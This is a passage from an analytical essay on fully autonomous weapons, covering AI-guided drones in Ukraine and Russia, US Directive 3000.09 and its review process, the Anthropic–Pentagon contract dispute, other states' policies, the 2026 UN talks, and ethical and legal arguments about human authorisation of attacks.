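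An automated attack requires much less than what CSIS calls "true end-to-end edge autonomy", in which a drone receives a goal and then plans its route, navigates without satellites, finds the target and works out how to strike it. The Harpy flies to an area that its users have programmed and can attack in only one way, but it does so without human approval. This difference may explain why CSIS's statements about the V2U appear to conflict. CSIS says that nobody has fielded end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true if "end-to-end" is a stricter standard than "fully autonomous".

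### Drones that follow a human choice

With most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, a human operator finds and designates the target, and software steers the drone for the last few seconds, even if jamming has cut the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and Hindustan Times reports that both sides use it routinely. One Ukrainian company sells an add-on module starting at $150 and claims that it raises hit rates two to five times.

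A person acts between sensing and firing here, so the attack is not fully automated, but little is left to automate. In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, each drone had to detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, lock on to it and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry said a human makes the decision to use the technology. If that decision only means switching on the software, rather than choosing a particular vehicle, the drone may be selecting the target itself.

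Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, combined remote control with this kind of guidance. The drones took off from lorry-mounted cabins with remote-controlled roofs, thousands of kilometres from the people in charge. The launch was remote rather than automatic, although nobody stood nearby. Operators then chose the groups of targets, but it is unclear from public accounts how often the software chose which aircraft in a group a drone hit.

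### The reports of 2026

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode", searching for targets and attacking them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar.

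If this is accurate, the drones chose every target, because the people who sent them had no video and no way to communicate with them. But the evidence is weak. Kokhanovskyy was not there, according to Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026), and there is no recording of the attack. The unit later sent piloted drones over the area, found a few dead soldiers and a truck, and concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. Something else could have hit them, since that stretch of front was heavily contested. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test.

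A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). This is consistent with Kokhanovskyy, who describes a single trial by an unnamed unit, but it suggests that the method had not spread to that commander's pilots.

The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left much better evidence. It was a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing aircraft. Its operators had sent it towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, but on the way it hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It never reached the propane tank, or whatever else it would have attacked. Investigators used its equipment and code, rather than what it struck, to work out how it chose targets.

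Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, called the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*. The module is not enough alone, because the same computer could run last-mile guidance for an operator. The missing antenna matters at least as much. Without one, nobody could have chosen a target or consented to an attack during the flight, even if the drone had not yet picked a target itself when it hit the wall. The code supplies the remaining evidence, because it listed the kinds of object to attack.

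Investigators had also found similar wreckage before the July attack, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna, so the evidence comes from more than one damaged aircraft. However, no neutral laboratory has published an examination of the code.

Ukraine has tested a comparable system. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, told the New York Times that the country had tested a fully autonomous system on fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. His statement is somewhat credible because it is in tension with Ukraine's official position, which Small Wars Journal summarises as barring AI from the final stage of an interception. He did not say how often the system had picked the right object.

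### What a weapon can do and what its users let it do

Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly complete a mission alone, but they wait for an operator's consent before attacking. Evidence of what a weapon can do is therefore not enough to establish how people use it. The company's software, Lattice, lets the drones recognise and track targets and coordinate as a group. Just Security attributes the consent step to both the system's design and standard procedure.

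The operator's consent is part of how Anduril and its customers run the Altius, and does not prove that the drone could not attack without it. The drone's ability to complete an attack alone also does not mean that it does so in combat. Claims about that ability need some caution, because much of the information comes from Anduril, and Just Security warns that defence contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

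Software can also change what a weapon is able to do. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that Anduril is building for the US Air Force, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight. The Air Force calls the jet semi-autonomous, and nothing suggests that either program would let it attack without permission. But inspecting only the airframe will not reveal what such an aircraft can do, so it makes more sense to ask whether a weapon can attack by itself with its current software.

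### The argument from interlocks

Armed forces often keep their weapons in a state where they cannot fire without a person. The launchers may be on standby, the firing circuit may need a key, and the warhead may need a code that the crew does not have. Some people conclude from this that an automated launch is impossible.

Barriers that prevent a weapon from launching without human authorisation do not show that a fully automated launch is technically impossible, because people fitted those barriers and can remove them. Near Karbala in 2003, a Patriot system could not fire while its launchers were on standby, but it apparently fired as soon as an officer had them made ready.

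The barriers that separate a weapon from automatic firing fall into four kinds, and they support different conclusions.

| Barrier | Example | What removes it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | An empty launcher, or the key switch on an Aegis ship | Loading the launcher or turning the key | The weapon cannot fire in its present state |
| Coded | The unlocking code for a nuclear weapon, or software that waits for an operator's consent | Sending the right signal, or changing the lock or software | The weapon cannot fire until it receives that signal |
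| Procedural | An order to use Patriot only in semi-automatic mode | A new order, a mistake or disobedience | How commanders want people to use the weapon |
| Legal | A statute against automatic nuclear launch | Repeal, an exception or a breach | What lawmakers permit |

A physical barrier is the best protection against an accident in the short term, because no software fault can launch a missile from an empty launcher. But it works only while it is in place, and its value depends on how long people would need to undo it. Engineers could also replace a hand-operated switch with one that a computer operates.

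Codes alone do not make an automated launch impossible. Neither a crew nor a computer can guess the code that unlocks a nuclear missile, but a computer can store the code and send it, and only a human decision keeps the code out of the computer. The same is true of the signal that indicates human intent to an American warhead. Designers forbid the weapon to store the signal's pattern because it could then produce the signal without a human. This precaution makes sense only because automation is possible.

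A fully automated nuclear launch system would connect sensors, a decision rule and the launch codes with no person in between. Soviet engineers came fairly close with Perimeter, and could easily have replaced its duty crew with a decision rule. No public evidence shows that any country has built a fully automated system. We can therefore only infer that an automatic nuclear launch is possible from the fact that the parts work, whereas mines and air defences that fire automatically already exist.

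Procedural and legal barriers do not remove a weapon's ability to launch automatically, and they work only if people obey them. Patriot kept its automatic mode when commanders ordered crews to use it manually, and a crew could have broken the order by accident. If anything, a legal ban is mild evidence that an automated launch is possible, because legislators seldom forbid what nobody could do.

The argument from interlocks is sound if it is limited to the claim that a particular weapon, in a particular state, will not fire unless a person acts. That claim is useful, and an armed force can make it true by checking each barrier, but it does not establish what the same weapon would do after someone had removed the barriers.

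### Decoys, unfamiliar surroundings and lost links

A weapon can fire automatically even if it is unreliable. When a Phalanx gun shot at a cloud of chaff in 1991, its automatic firing worked even though its target recognition failed. Unreliability is still a common objection, and a good reason not to use these weapons. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert says it is too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone could develop a fault and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

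Decoys exploit the difference between a target and its profile. Tom's Hardware reported that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. The sheeting only has to make the tank look different from the pictures the software was trained on, even if a person would still recognise it. An attacker can respond by training the software on pictures of tanks behind sheeting, and the defenders can then change the sheeting.

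Unfamiliar surroundings cause errors even when nobody is trying to cause them, and errors add up during a search. Take a drone with one warhead that looks at 200 vehicles in random order, only one of which is a proper target, and attacks the first match. It recognises the target 90% of the time and mistakes any other vehicle for it only 1% of the time. If *k* other vehicles come first, the drone passes all of them correctly with a probability of 0.99ᵏ. Averaging over every possible position of the target gives its chance of hitting the right vehicle:

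0.9 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / (200 × 0.01) ≈ 39%

The drone attacks the right vehicle about 39% of the time, a wrong one about 60% of the time, and nothing 1% of the time. If the area holds only 20 vehicles, it attacks the right one 82% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, with equally good recognition software. Users can therefore make a mediocre weapon much safer by having it search among fewer vehicles. These figures assume that the drone's error rates stay the same in a new place, which they may not.

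Nobody has published error rates like these for the drones in Ukraine. Kokhanovskyy's ten quadcopters reportedly killed a few soldiers and hit one truck, but we do not know how many missed, crashed or attacked existing wrecks. Even if the test was a technical success, ten good pilots might have achieved more with the same drones.

If jamming cuts the radio link, a drone that must wait for an operator's consent cannot attack unless its designers programmed it to carry on. A drone that needs no consent can still attack, which is a large part of its appeal to both armies. But without a link nobody can call it off, and the people who sent the Molniya to Zaporizhzhia could only wait to hear what it had hit.

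## Whether governments and armed forces allow automated launch

No treaty bans all weapons that attack without a person approving the shot, although some treaties restrict particular kinds, such as anti-personnel mines. The law of war still binds the people who use such weapons. Beyond that, each government makes its own rules. The United States has published some of the most detailed rules, which allow conventional weapons to attack automatically under certain conditions.

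### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not require a human in the loop, and they may exercise that judgment when they plan an attack or switch a weapon on. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* and ran the Pentagon office that worked on the 2023 text, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The revision added a flow chart and a working group, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

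The directive's main safeguard is a review by three senior officials before formal development of an autonomous weapon and another before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

Some weapons do not need this review:

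- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to select their own targets.
- Weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they may select only equipment as targets, not people.
- Weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, with the same two restrictions.
- Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as a jammer does.

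The second exemption covers Phalanx, the automatic gun on warships. It would also cover a gun that protects a base by shooting down drones, but that gun would need the senior review if it also selected soldiers approaching the fence as targets. Weapons under this exemption still need testing and legal review.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of four officials. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. But the waiver clause covers only the senior review and doesn't lift the directive's separate requirements for human judgment, testing and a legal review.

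### A drone goes through the review

Suppose a company offers the US Army a drone with a single warhead. A crew sends it to a square of land five kilometres across, where it looks for self-propelled guns. In "consent" mode it sends an operator a picture of each gun it finds and waits for approval. In "search" mode it attacks the first gun it recognises, and nobody can call it back.

The first step in the directive's flow chart exempts a weapon from senior review if an earlier approval covers it or its users intend only semi-autonomous use. The drone meets neither condition, because the Army wants search mode. It also fails to qualify for the other exemptions, because it is not a defensive weapon and its warhead is lethal, so it needs the review.

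The drone could have skipped the review, with no change to its hardware, if the Army had said it would use only consent mode. Officials would have had to record that intention, and commanders would have needed approval to use search mode later.

In the first review, the three officials look at the design and the plans to verify that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgment when the Army plans and carries out attacks as it expects to. The Army could argue that an officer will choose the square, check it for civilians and set a time limit. The Department of Defense does not say whether that is enough for a drone that nobody can recall, so the three officials must decide.

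The officials must also verify that the design and the planned use account for the risk to anything that is not a target. A drone with a fairly good recognition system can hit the wrong vehicle more often than the right one if it searches among 200 vehicles. The Army would have a better case if it promised to use search mode only where there was little other traffic. The officials also check how the design handles failures and tampering, whether there are plans for realistic tests and for following the department's principles on AI, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

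The officials hold the second review once the drone has been built. The Army must then show that it has tested the drone under realistic conditions, including against an enemy's countermeasures, and that trained operators can readily understand the controls. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the drone quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour. Someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or use that could make it fail, and lawyers must have finished their review.

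If the officials approve this type of drone, a captain may launch it in search mode, provided the rules of engagement allow it. The captain authorises one use of the weapon, but no one approves an attack on the particular gun it destroys. The Pentagon can therefore permit an automated attack under this directive, though a commander may still order crews to stay in consent mode.

If programmers trained the drone to attack supply lorries in towns, the Army would have to go back to the senior officials for a new review, because the targets and the surroundings would both differ substantially from the approved ones. Retraining it on better pictures of the same guns might not count as a substantial change, even if it then made different errors. The directive requires further testing in that case but does not specify how large a change must be to require a new review.

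Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are, because the Pentagon does not publish a list of the weapons it has approved and rejected.

### Doctrine, memorandum and bill

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes further than the directive in describing what commanders might want. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

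That is a forecast and does not permit anyone to use such a system now. An appendix warns that automation does not replace human thinking, and the doctrine makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. It acknowledges that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Pentagon has not released the document.

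A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That is hard to reconcile with Phalanx in automatic mode, unless the gun's shots do not count as critical decisions. Another official went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, claiming that, according to the directive, American forces have never used autonomous capabilities without an operator in the loop. The directive's rules contain no such statement, and they allow autonomous weapons that pass the review. The officials may have been describing current practice accurately, but commanders could change that practice without breaking the directive.

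The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the directive to be updated within 90 days of 5 June. The new version is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity here than change". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had opposed an automated nuclear response, called the deadline tight.

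The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. The Pentagon may have finished a new one and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine, in which case the published rules would no longer be in force.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would write parts of the 2023 directive into law, including the senior review. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also require weapons to allow operators to supervise them, include ways to intervene in or end an attack, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

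These additions could matter more than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the draft repeats without clarifying. The hypothetical drone could pass a review under the 2023 directive even though nobody can recall it in search mode. Under the Senate draft, its makers would probably have to add a radio link or persuade officials that an automatic time limit counts as a way to end an attack. Jamming would make a radio link unreliable. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it does not oppose autonomous weapons in general.

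Congress was still negotiating the final act at the end of November. Even if these draft provisions survive, they would ban automation outright only for nuclear launch decisions and would still allow automated attacks by conventional weapons.

The Pentagon is building an organisation to use more autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its first operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

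The command's mission is to build and supply uncrewed weapons quickly and cheaply. The published plan does not exempt it from the senior reviews, and many of its drones will presumably have an operator who picks the targets. Still, the three officials could soon face far more requests than when autonomous weapons were rarer.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

For several months in 2026 the sharpest American argument about fully autonomous weapons was over a contract. In January Hegseth ordered a policy that would require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, as the Arms Control Association reports. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using on classified networks, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. (It also objected to domestic mass surveillance.)

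Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. In a public statement in February, he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. His objection rested largely on the limits of current models.

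The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

Even if neither side wanted to use Claude in such a weapon, they could not agree on a sentence saying so because it would have affected who could change the rule. "Any lawful use" includes whatever the directive permits, and the Pentagon can grant a waiver or rewrite the directive. It could not have dropped Anthropic's contract term without Anthropic's agreement.

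The Pentagon reasonably worried about that arrangement, because a company and an army could easily disagree about whether a missile-defence system with a supervising officer is "fully autonomous", and an army would not want to settle the question during an attack. In Anthropic's favour, the people who built a model may know best where it fails, and suppliers of other components can refuse to sell them for purposes they were not designed for. A clause describing the prohibited functions, such as selecting a target and firing without an operator's consent, would have addressed some of the Pentagon's worry.

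The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked measures against the company because she thought they were probably unlawful retaliation for its public stance. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. Both early rulings concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, not whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Claude would be reliable enough for one.

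The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position on the wider question of suppliers' power. It directs agencies to write contracts that prevent a supplier from disabling or degrading an important system without federal approval. A company can still refuse to sign, but enforcing a limit by withdrawing will be much harder once the armed forces depend on its model. The Pentagon also has other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

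Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would still have allowed most military uses of its models. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. If officers approved those attacks, the weapons were not fully autonomous in Anthropic's sense, even if each approval took very little time.

### Five other countries

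Other governments have mostly set out their policies in short statements and UN speeches, which contain less detail about procedure than the American directive.

| Country | Stated policy on human control | Attitude to a binding treaty | Known practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Human involvement suited to the context, throughout a weapon's life | Has argued that existing law is enough | Uses Phalanx; had Brimstone modified so that a person could guide it |
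| China | Has supported a ban on using a narrow class of fully autonomous weapons | Open to one on that narrow class | Little public evidence |
| Russia | Each state should choose its own form of control | Opposes one | Drones that reportedly choose targets, such as the V2U |
| Israel | Human judgement, which people may exercise well before an attack | Opposes one | Makes the Harpy; uses software to propose targets |
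| Ukraine | A human makes the decision to attack | Supports or would accept one | Mostly operator-chosen targets; has tested full autonomy |

The British government says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. What this rules out depends heavily on the definition of "autonomous". In 2017 British military doctrine called a machine "autonomous" only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon could do at the time. The government later moved away from that definition and promised in 2022 to oppose weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". "Context-appropriate" allows about as much discretion as the American "appropriate", so British commanders could probably justify automatic fire against incoming missiles under either policy.

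China's position is much less strict than it sounds. In 2018 its delegates supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. They described such weapons by five features, including the absence of human control throughout the process, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate effects and an ability to learn beyond what people expect. The Harpy would not fit this description, because people set its search area and it looks for a particular kind of radar. If a weapon needs all five features to fall under the ban, China would give up very little, because hardly any government would want to build such a weapon.

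Israeli delegates have told the UN talks that people apply judgement throughout a weapon's life, from research and programming to the decision to use it. The Harpy fits this description because its designers, testers and crew all exercise judgement, even though none of them chooses the radar it destroys. Russia's position is even more permissive, because a government that chooses its own form of control is very unlikely to fail to meet it.

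Ukraine has more reason than almost any other country to want drones that keep working under jamming, and a former minister says it has tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. Yet it was among the states that supported or would accept a treaty protocol in November, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian. Ukraine might reasonably prefer a rule that binds both sides while refusing to give up a weapon that Russia is already using. If Russian autonomous drones began to work much better than piloted ones, Ukraine would therefore come under pressure to relax its stated rule that a human decides.

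### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement that all the others want.

Before the review conference of November 2026, supporters of a treaty had some reason for optimism. A group of government experts had spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. The experts reached consensus partly by leaving open whether the agreement would be binding. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In a General Assembly committee in October,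 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference launch those negotiations, but it didn't. The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report in Mint. The experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

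Campaigners blamed Russia above all for obstructing the talks. The United States also opposed binding rules, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as another opponent.

People disagreed about how much the conference had achieved. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had missed an opportunity. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

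Nakamitsu is right that this is a formal step forward, because states had not previously agreed to work out an instrument together. But in 2028 the same states will have to decide by consensus whether the instrument binds them, so those that resisted this year will still have a veto. This year's outcome does not change what armed forces may do before then.

Supporters could avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. They could then agree on stronger rules, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the mine ban, and the United States and Russia have recently resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. A treaty could still influence states that stay out, by making the weapons harder to export or by embarrassing allies who use them, but it would not stop a Russian operator from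 launching one.

### What restrains commanders apart from the rules

Armed forces still have people choose most of their targets, even though the rules allow more automation. Officers have their own reasons to be cautious, including the risk of blame. American officials say that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI. A captain who sends the hypothetical drone out in search mode will have to answer for whatever it hits, and may prefer consent mode for that reason alone.

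The strength of this restraint depends on whether anybody is punished. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, US Central Command found no negligence in the first case and said no disciplinary action was warranted in the other. But investigators held the captain of the Gettysburg responsible for firing at two American jets in 2024. Criminal law is a weaker threat, since courts generally convict people of war crimes for deliberate or reckless acts, not honest mistakes. An officer who followed the manual and launched an approved weapon would have a good defence, so a thorough review might make officers less afraid to use search mode.

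Training can help officers recognise when a weapon is unsuitable. The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have learned what a system can and cannot do, and to keep reviewing the training. Many of the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to fire early and trust the machine, which shows why these requirements are necessary and that a unit can teach the wrong lesson.

Before a weapon's first battle, a commander has little besides testing to judge it by, and the testing must be extensive. If the Army wants to be 95% confident that the drone attacks the wrong kind of object in fewer than 1% of its attacks, it needs 299 trials without a mistake, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. A single mistake would raise the number of trials needed. The test conditions would also have to resemble those in which the Army plans to use the drone, and the Army might have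 to repeat many of the trials after a major software update. Simulations cost less, but they can replace real trials only to the extent that they reproduce the mistakes the drone would make in actual use.

The directive makes one official responsible for overseeing minimum standards of risk and reliability, but contains no figures. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, even though the Senate draft would give that office more work.

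The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects and published the results in October. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The survey does not show that anyone has broken the directive, but it makes assurances of careful oversight less convincing.

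In September Hegseth also told the department to treat delay as a risk when it approves weapons against drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish reviewing these weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, and officials should give interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Slow approval can cost lives when drones are attacking a base, and the memo does not change the rules on when crews may fire. But many anti-drone weapons that fire automatically would qualify for the exemption from senior review, so these faster reviews may be the main checks on them.

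The decision to allow automated launch depends greatly on whether soldiers trust the weapon. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a new directive because he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first. Their reaction to past failures partly supports this. After Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, the Air Force insisted on approving every shot, without waiting for a policy change. But commanders can lose their caution just as quickly. A unit that loses half its piloted drones to jamming may accept a search mode that its officers would have refused a year earlier.

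## Whether a human should have to authorise every attack

Armed forces may drop their caution about automatic attacks once it starts to cost them, so many people want a rule that a human must authorise every attack. Such a rule could require any of three things:

- A human authorises each target, by approving an attack on a particular tank, ship or person.
- A human authorises each launch, by approving the departure of each missile or drone, or each burst from a gun.
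- A human authorises each mission, by approving attacks on a class of target within a set area and period.

A Harpy crew authorises a launch and a mission, but not an attack on any particular radar. A captain who puts Phalanx in automatic mode authorises only a mission. With an automatic retaliation system, humans would authorise the targets but not the launch. An argument that humans must authorise one of the three (launch, mission or target) may therefore fail to show that they must authorise the other two.

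### Responsibility for a machine's choice

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The software has no fault and nobody has confused its orders. The machine had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks whom a court should try, and argues as follows:

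1. An army fights justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, if they warned the army about the weapon's limits or if it has learned to behave in ways they could not predict.
3. The commander cannot, if the orders did not determine what the machine chose.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to send such a machine to war.

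Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers. Children make enough of their own choices that the officers who send them into battle do not fully control them, but they are too young to bear the blame.

The claim about the commander is the easiest to dispute. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may land in the wrong place, and we hold that officer responsible if they do. Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but rejects it for one that really chooses its targets, because we would then be punishing the officer for a choice the officer did not make.

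Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can solve the problem. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could give a "blank check" and accept responsibility for whatever the machines do. That would give the victims' relatives someone to hold accountable, and a general who might go to prison for a drone's mistakes would probably insist on thorough tests. But Sparrow wants someone who can fairly be blamed. Agreeing to take the blame for an atrocity does not make a person guilty of it, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's sentence for theft does not become guilty of the theft.

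Sparrow's argument is limited to machines that form and revise their own aims. He says that existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. People who launch a Harpy can foresee that it will attack a certain type of radar, so we can fairly blame them if launching it was reckless. For weapons like this, responsibility requires only that a human who understands the weapon authorise each mission.

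The argument supports having a human authorise each target if nobody could predict the machine's choices. Sparrow thinks human approval of every decision to use lethal force would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, although he expects armies to stop requiring it eventually. He also questions whether we could blame a pilot who relied on an AI's incorrect display when approving an attack.

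### Dignity

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Christof Heyns objects to fully autonomous weapons even if they kill only people soldiers may kill under the law of war. Heyns, a human rights lawyer, had called for national moratoria on these weapons in 2013, when he was investigating unlawful killings for the UN.

Heyns's first premise is that people keep their dignity even when they are lawful targets. Dignity entitles them to be treated as individuals, so before an attack somebody must consider whether killing is necessary in this case. A machine cannot do this, because it has no understanding of what a life is worth. The people who program it cannot do it either, because they decide in advance about hypothetical situations. He concludes that a fully autonomous weapon reduces its victim to an object to destroy.

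He also cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the law of war implicitly requires a deliberate human decision. On this view, humans have no authority to kill without applying their minds, so they have no such authority to delegate to a machine.

Heyns compares programming an autonomous weapon to passing a law that imposes the death penalty on everybody who meets certain criteria. Many lawyers think such laws violate the right to life because they prevent the judge from considering the individual defendant.

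Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for the enemy. The strongest objection is that ordinary weapons, such as artillery shells, do not recognise people either. A reply with almost the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". Soldiers under bombardment, for example, cannot plead with gunners 20 kilometres away.

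Heyns concedes that people under attack often have no real chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity, but thinks it matters that the possibility exists. He asks for deliberation somewhere in the decisions that lead to an attack, not before every shot. A commander who shells a trench has at least judged that the soldiers in it are worth attacking today. Someone who sends out a machine to kill any enemy soldier it finds this week has made no judgement about the particular people it will find. The difference is one of degree, because a commander who shells a whole forest where the enemy may be hiding also knows little about the people there.

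The dignity argument supports having a human authorise each target when the target is a person. It does not support having a human authorise each launch, since a person could launch a drone without knowing whom it would kill. It also has little bearing on attacks against incoming missiles, which carry no people.

Heyns allows for weapons that finish an attack on their own. In one of his examples, an enemy commander is in a building with civilians, and an army might lawfully bomb the whole building. A machine that could enter and attack only the commander might spare the civilians. He thinks this could count as meaningful human control, partly because a human has identified the target, the space is confined and the machine strikes soon after its users deploy it.

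### The duty to verify a target

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, the people who plan an attack or decide to carry it out must take all feasible steps to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the weapon is about to hit the object that the information describes.

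These duties are the basis of a legal argument for human authorisation of each target. People have the duty to verify, and they must verify the particular launcher the weapon will strike, not launchers in general. When a crew activates a weapon that searches for its own target, nobody yet knows which object it will find. People can therefore complete the verification only after the weapon has found an object, so the weapon must not attack until they authorise it.

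Sari accepts most of this but not the conclusion. In his view, the people who plan an attack must make sure that verification takes place, but the article does not forbid them from using a machine for part of it. With a Harpy, for example, people settle in advance which radars are lawful targets and how close a match has to be, and the drone confirms that a particular radar qualifies.

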